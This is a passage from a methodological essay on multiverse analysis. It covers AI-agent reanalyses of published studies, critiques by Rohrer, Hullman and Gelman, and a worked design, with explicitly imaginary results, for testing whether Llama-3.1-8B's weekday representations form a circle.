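Even many agents may not try every reasonable path. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, and none used the year-to-year comparison that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged this. A fixed list of choices can also have gaps. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues' list did not cover about a third of the 1,120 decisions they recovered from their agents' work, and at least one of the missing decisions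 changed a conclusion.

Gao and Xiao split the work among three agents. One lists the possible analysis choices for a published study, another rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, and a third runs the remaining analyses. They tested this on ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten. Most alternative analyses gave estimates in the same direction as the published ones, but many were no longer significant. In two papers, no valid analysis gave a significant result in the published direction.

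Agreement between paths isn't enough, because paths that share a flaw can all be wrong. For example, the conclusion of another of the ten papers held in 91 of 192 paths, but only one of the 91 passed a placebo check, a test in a situation where the effect should be absent.

### When paths answer different questions

Gelman helped write the original multiverse paper, but in the later paper *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against taking the method too seriously. They think it works well for criticizing a study, because it shows what the researchers could easily have reported instead. They are more doubtful about using it to settle a scientific question.

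Researchers disagree about which analyses are reasonable. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues ran their own on the same datasets, focusing on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. After thousands of analyses, researchers were still arguing, now about which ones to include. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes asking many researchers to contribute to the list, so that at least no single team chooses every analysis.

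A deeper problem is that different paths may estimate different quantities. In the trading-volume example, both groups of agents could be right, because when a fund's price rises, the number of shares traded can fall while their total dollar value rises. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) therefore requires every path to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, the spread of results mixes uncertainty about a quantity's value with uncertainty about which quantity to estimate.

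Much of the spread in results, but not all of it, comes from analysts estimating different quantities. In an earlier project, 29 human teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and they disagreed widely. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis that greatly reduced the disagreement by keeping only analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. But Bertran and colleagues used the same soccer data, told every agent exactly what to estimate, and still got a wide spread.

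Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating the most common result as the most probable one. The number of analyses that produce a result depends on how many similar options the analyst included.

### A multiverse for the weekday circle

These objections affect how an analyst should design a multiverse for the weekday circle. The hard part is keeping different questions separate. Computing time isn't the obstacle, since Kumar and colleagues (with a grid of 4,860 cells) and Tiblias and colleagues have already run searches large enough for this.

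The claim to test is that the seven weekday centroids follow calendar order around a closed loop. A reasonable list of choices for Llama-3.1-8B might be:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 | 8 |
| Prompts, token and label | The seven rows of the next table | 7 |
| Components of the centroids | First two; first three; all six | 3 |
| Scaling | Original activations; each activation rescaled to length one | 2 |
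| Shape | Circle; arch from Monday to Sunday | 2 |

The label is the day used to group the activations. In "Two days from Monday is", it can be the day in the question (Monday) or the answer (Wednesday). Three kinds of prompt, two token positions and two labels give seven usable combinations rather than twelve, because only calendar questions have an answer to use as a label, and the web excerpts end on the day itself, so they have only one token position. This makes 8 × 7 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 672 paths, or 336 comparisons between a circle and an arch.

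For each path, the analyst records the share of the variation between the centroids that the shape accounts for. Both shapes have two adjustable features, so the average share when the days are shuffled is one third, however many components the analyst keeps. The two shapes are hard to tell apart with so few days, because even if the days formed a perfect circle, the arch's share would be 0.81, compared with 1 for the circle.

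Each combination of layer and row has six comparisons, one for each pairing of components and scaling. The analyst could mark a circle as present if, in all six, calendar order has a higher share than any of the other 359 orders and the circle beats the arch. The table below shows an imaginary outcome, loosely based on what Feucht and colleagues found about where circles appear in this model.

| Prompts | Token | Label | Layers with a circle |
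|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar questions | Day | Day in the question | All 8 |
| Calendar questions | Day | Answer | None |
| Calendar questions | Last | Day in the question | None |
| Calendar questions | Last | Answer | 22, 26, 30 |
| Short sentences | Day | Day named | All 8 |
| Short sentences | Last | Day named | None |
| Web text | Day | Day named | All 8 |

If each place counts as one vote, the circle wins 27 of 56, or 48%, which looks like a coin toss. Leaving out the three rows for the last token raises this to 24 of 32, or 75%, although no result has changed. The percentage mostly reflects which rows the analyst chose to include.

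The same table is clear when read as a map of the network. In this imaginary model, the day in the text forms a circle at its own token, and the answer forms another at the end of the prompt in late layers. The missing circle at the last token doesn't count against the one at "Monday", because both findings are true and describe different places in the network.

Disagreement among the six comparisons for one place means something different, because components and scaling are only ways of measuring the arrangement at that place. If calendar order wins with two components but not with all six, the analyst should limit the claim to the plane of greatest variance. If the answer changes with the scaling too, the evidence for a circle at that place is weak.

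The analyst can also use Simonsohn and colleagues' method to test each row as a whole. For each of the 360 possible orders of the days, the analyst averages the circle's share over all 48 combinations of layer, components and scaling in the row. If calendar order has the highest average, the p-value is 1/360, or 0.0028, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0071 for seven rows. Testing the 56 places separately would lower the threshold to 0.0009, which no weekday circle can reach because the smallest possible p-value is 1/360. The average is a better summary than the median, which could miss a circle present at only three of eight layers.

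An analyst could still choose the list of analyses after looking at the activations, or run several multiverse analyses and publish the most favourable. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole specification curve, which deals with both problems if the analyst also reports every multiverse analysis they ran. In the weekday example, this means fixing the rows and options in both tables before looking at the activations, and asking someone who doubts that the weekdays form a circle to add the analyses they expect would not show one.
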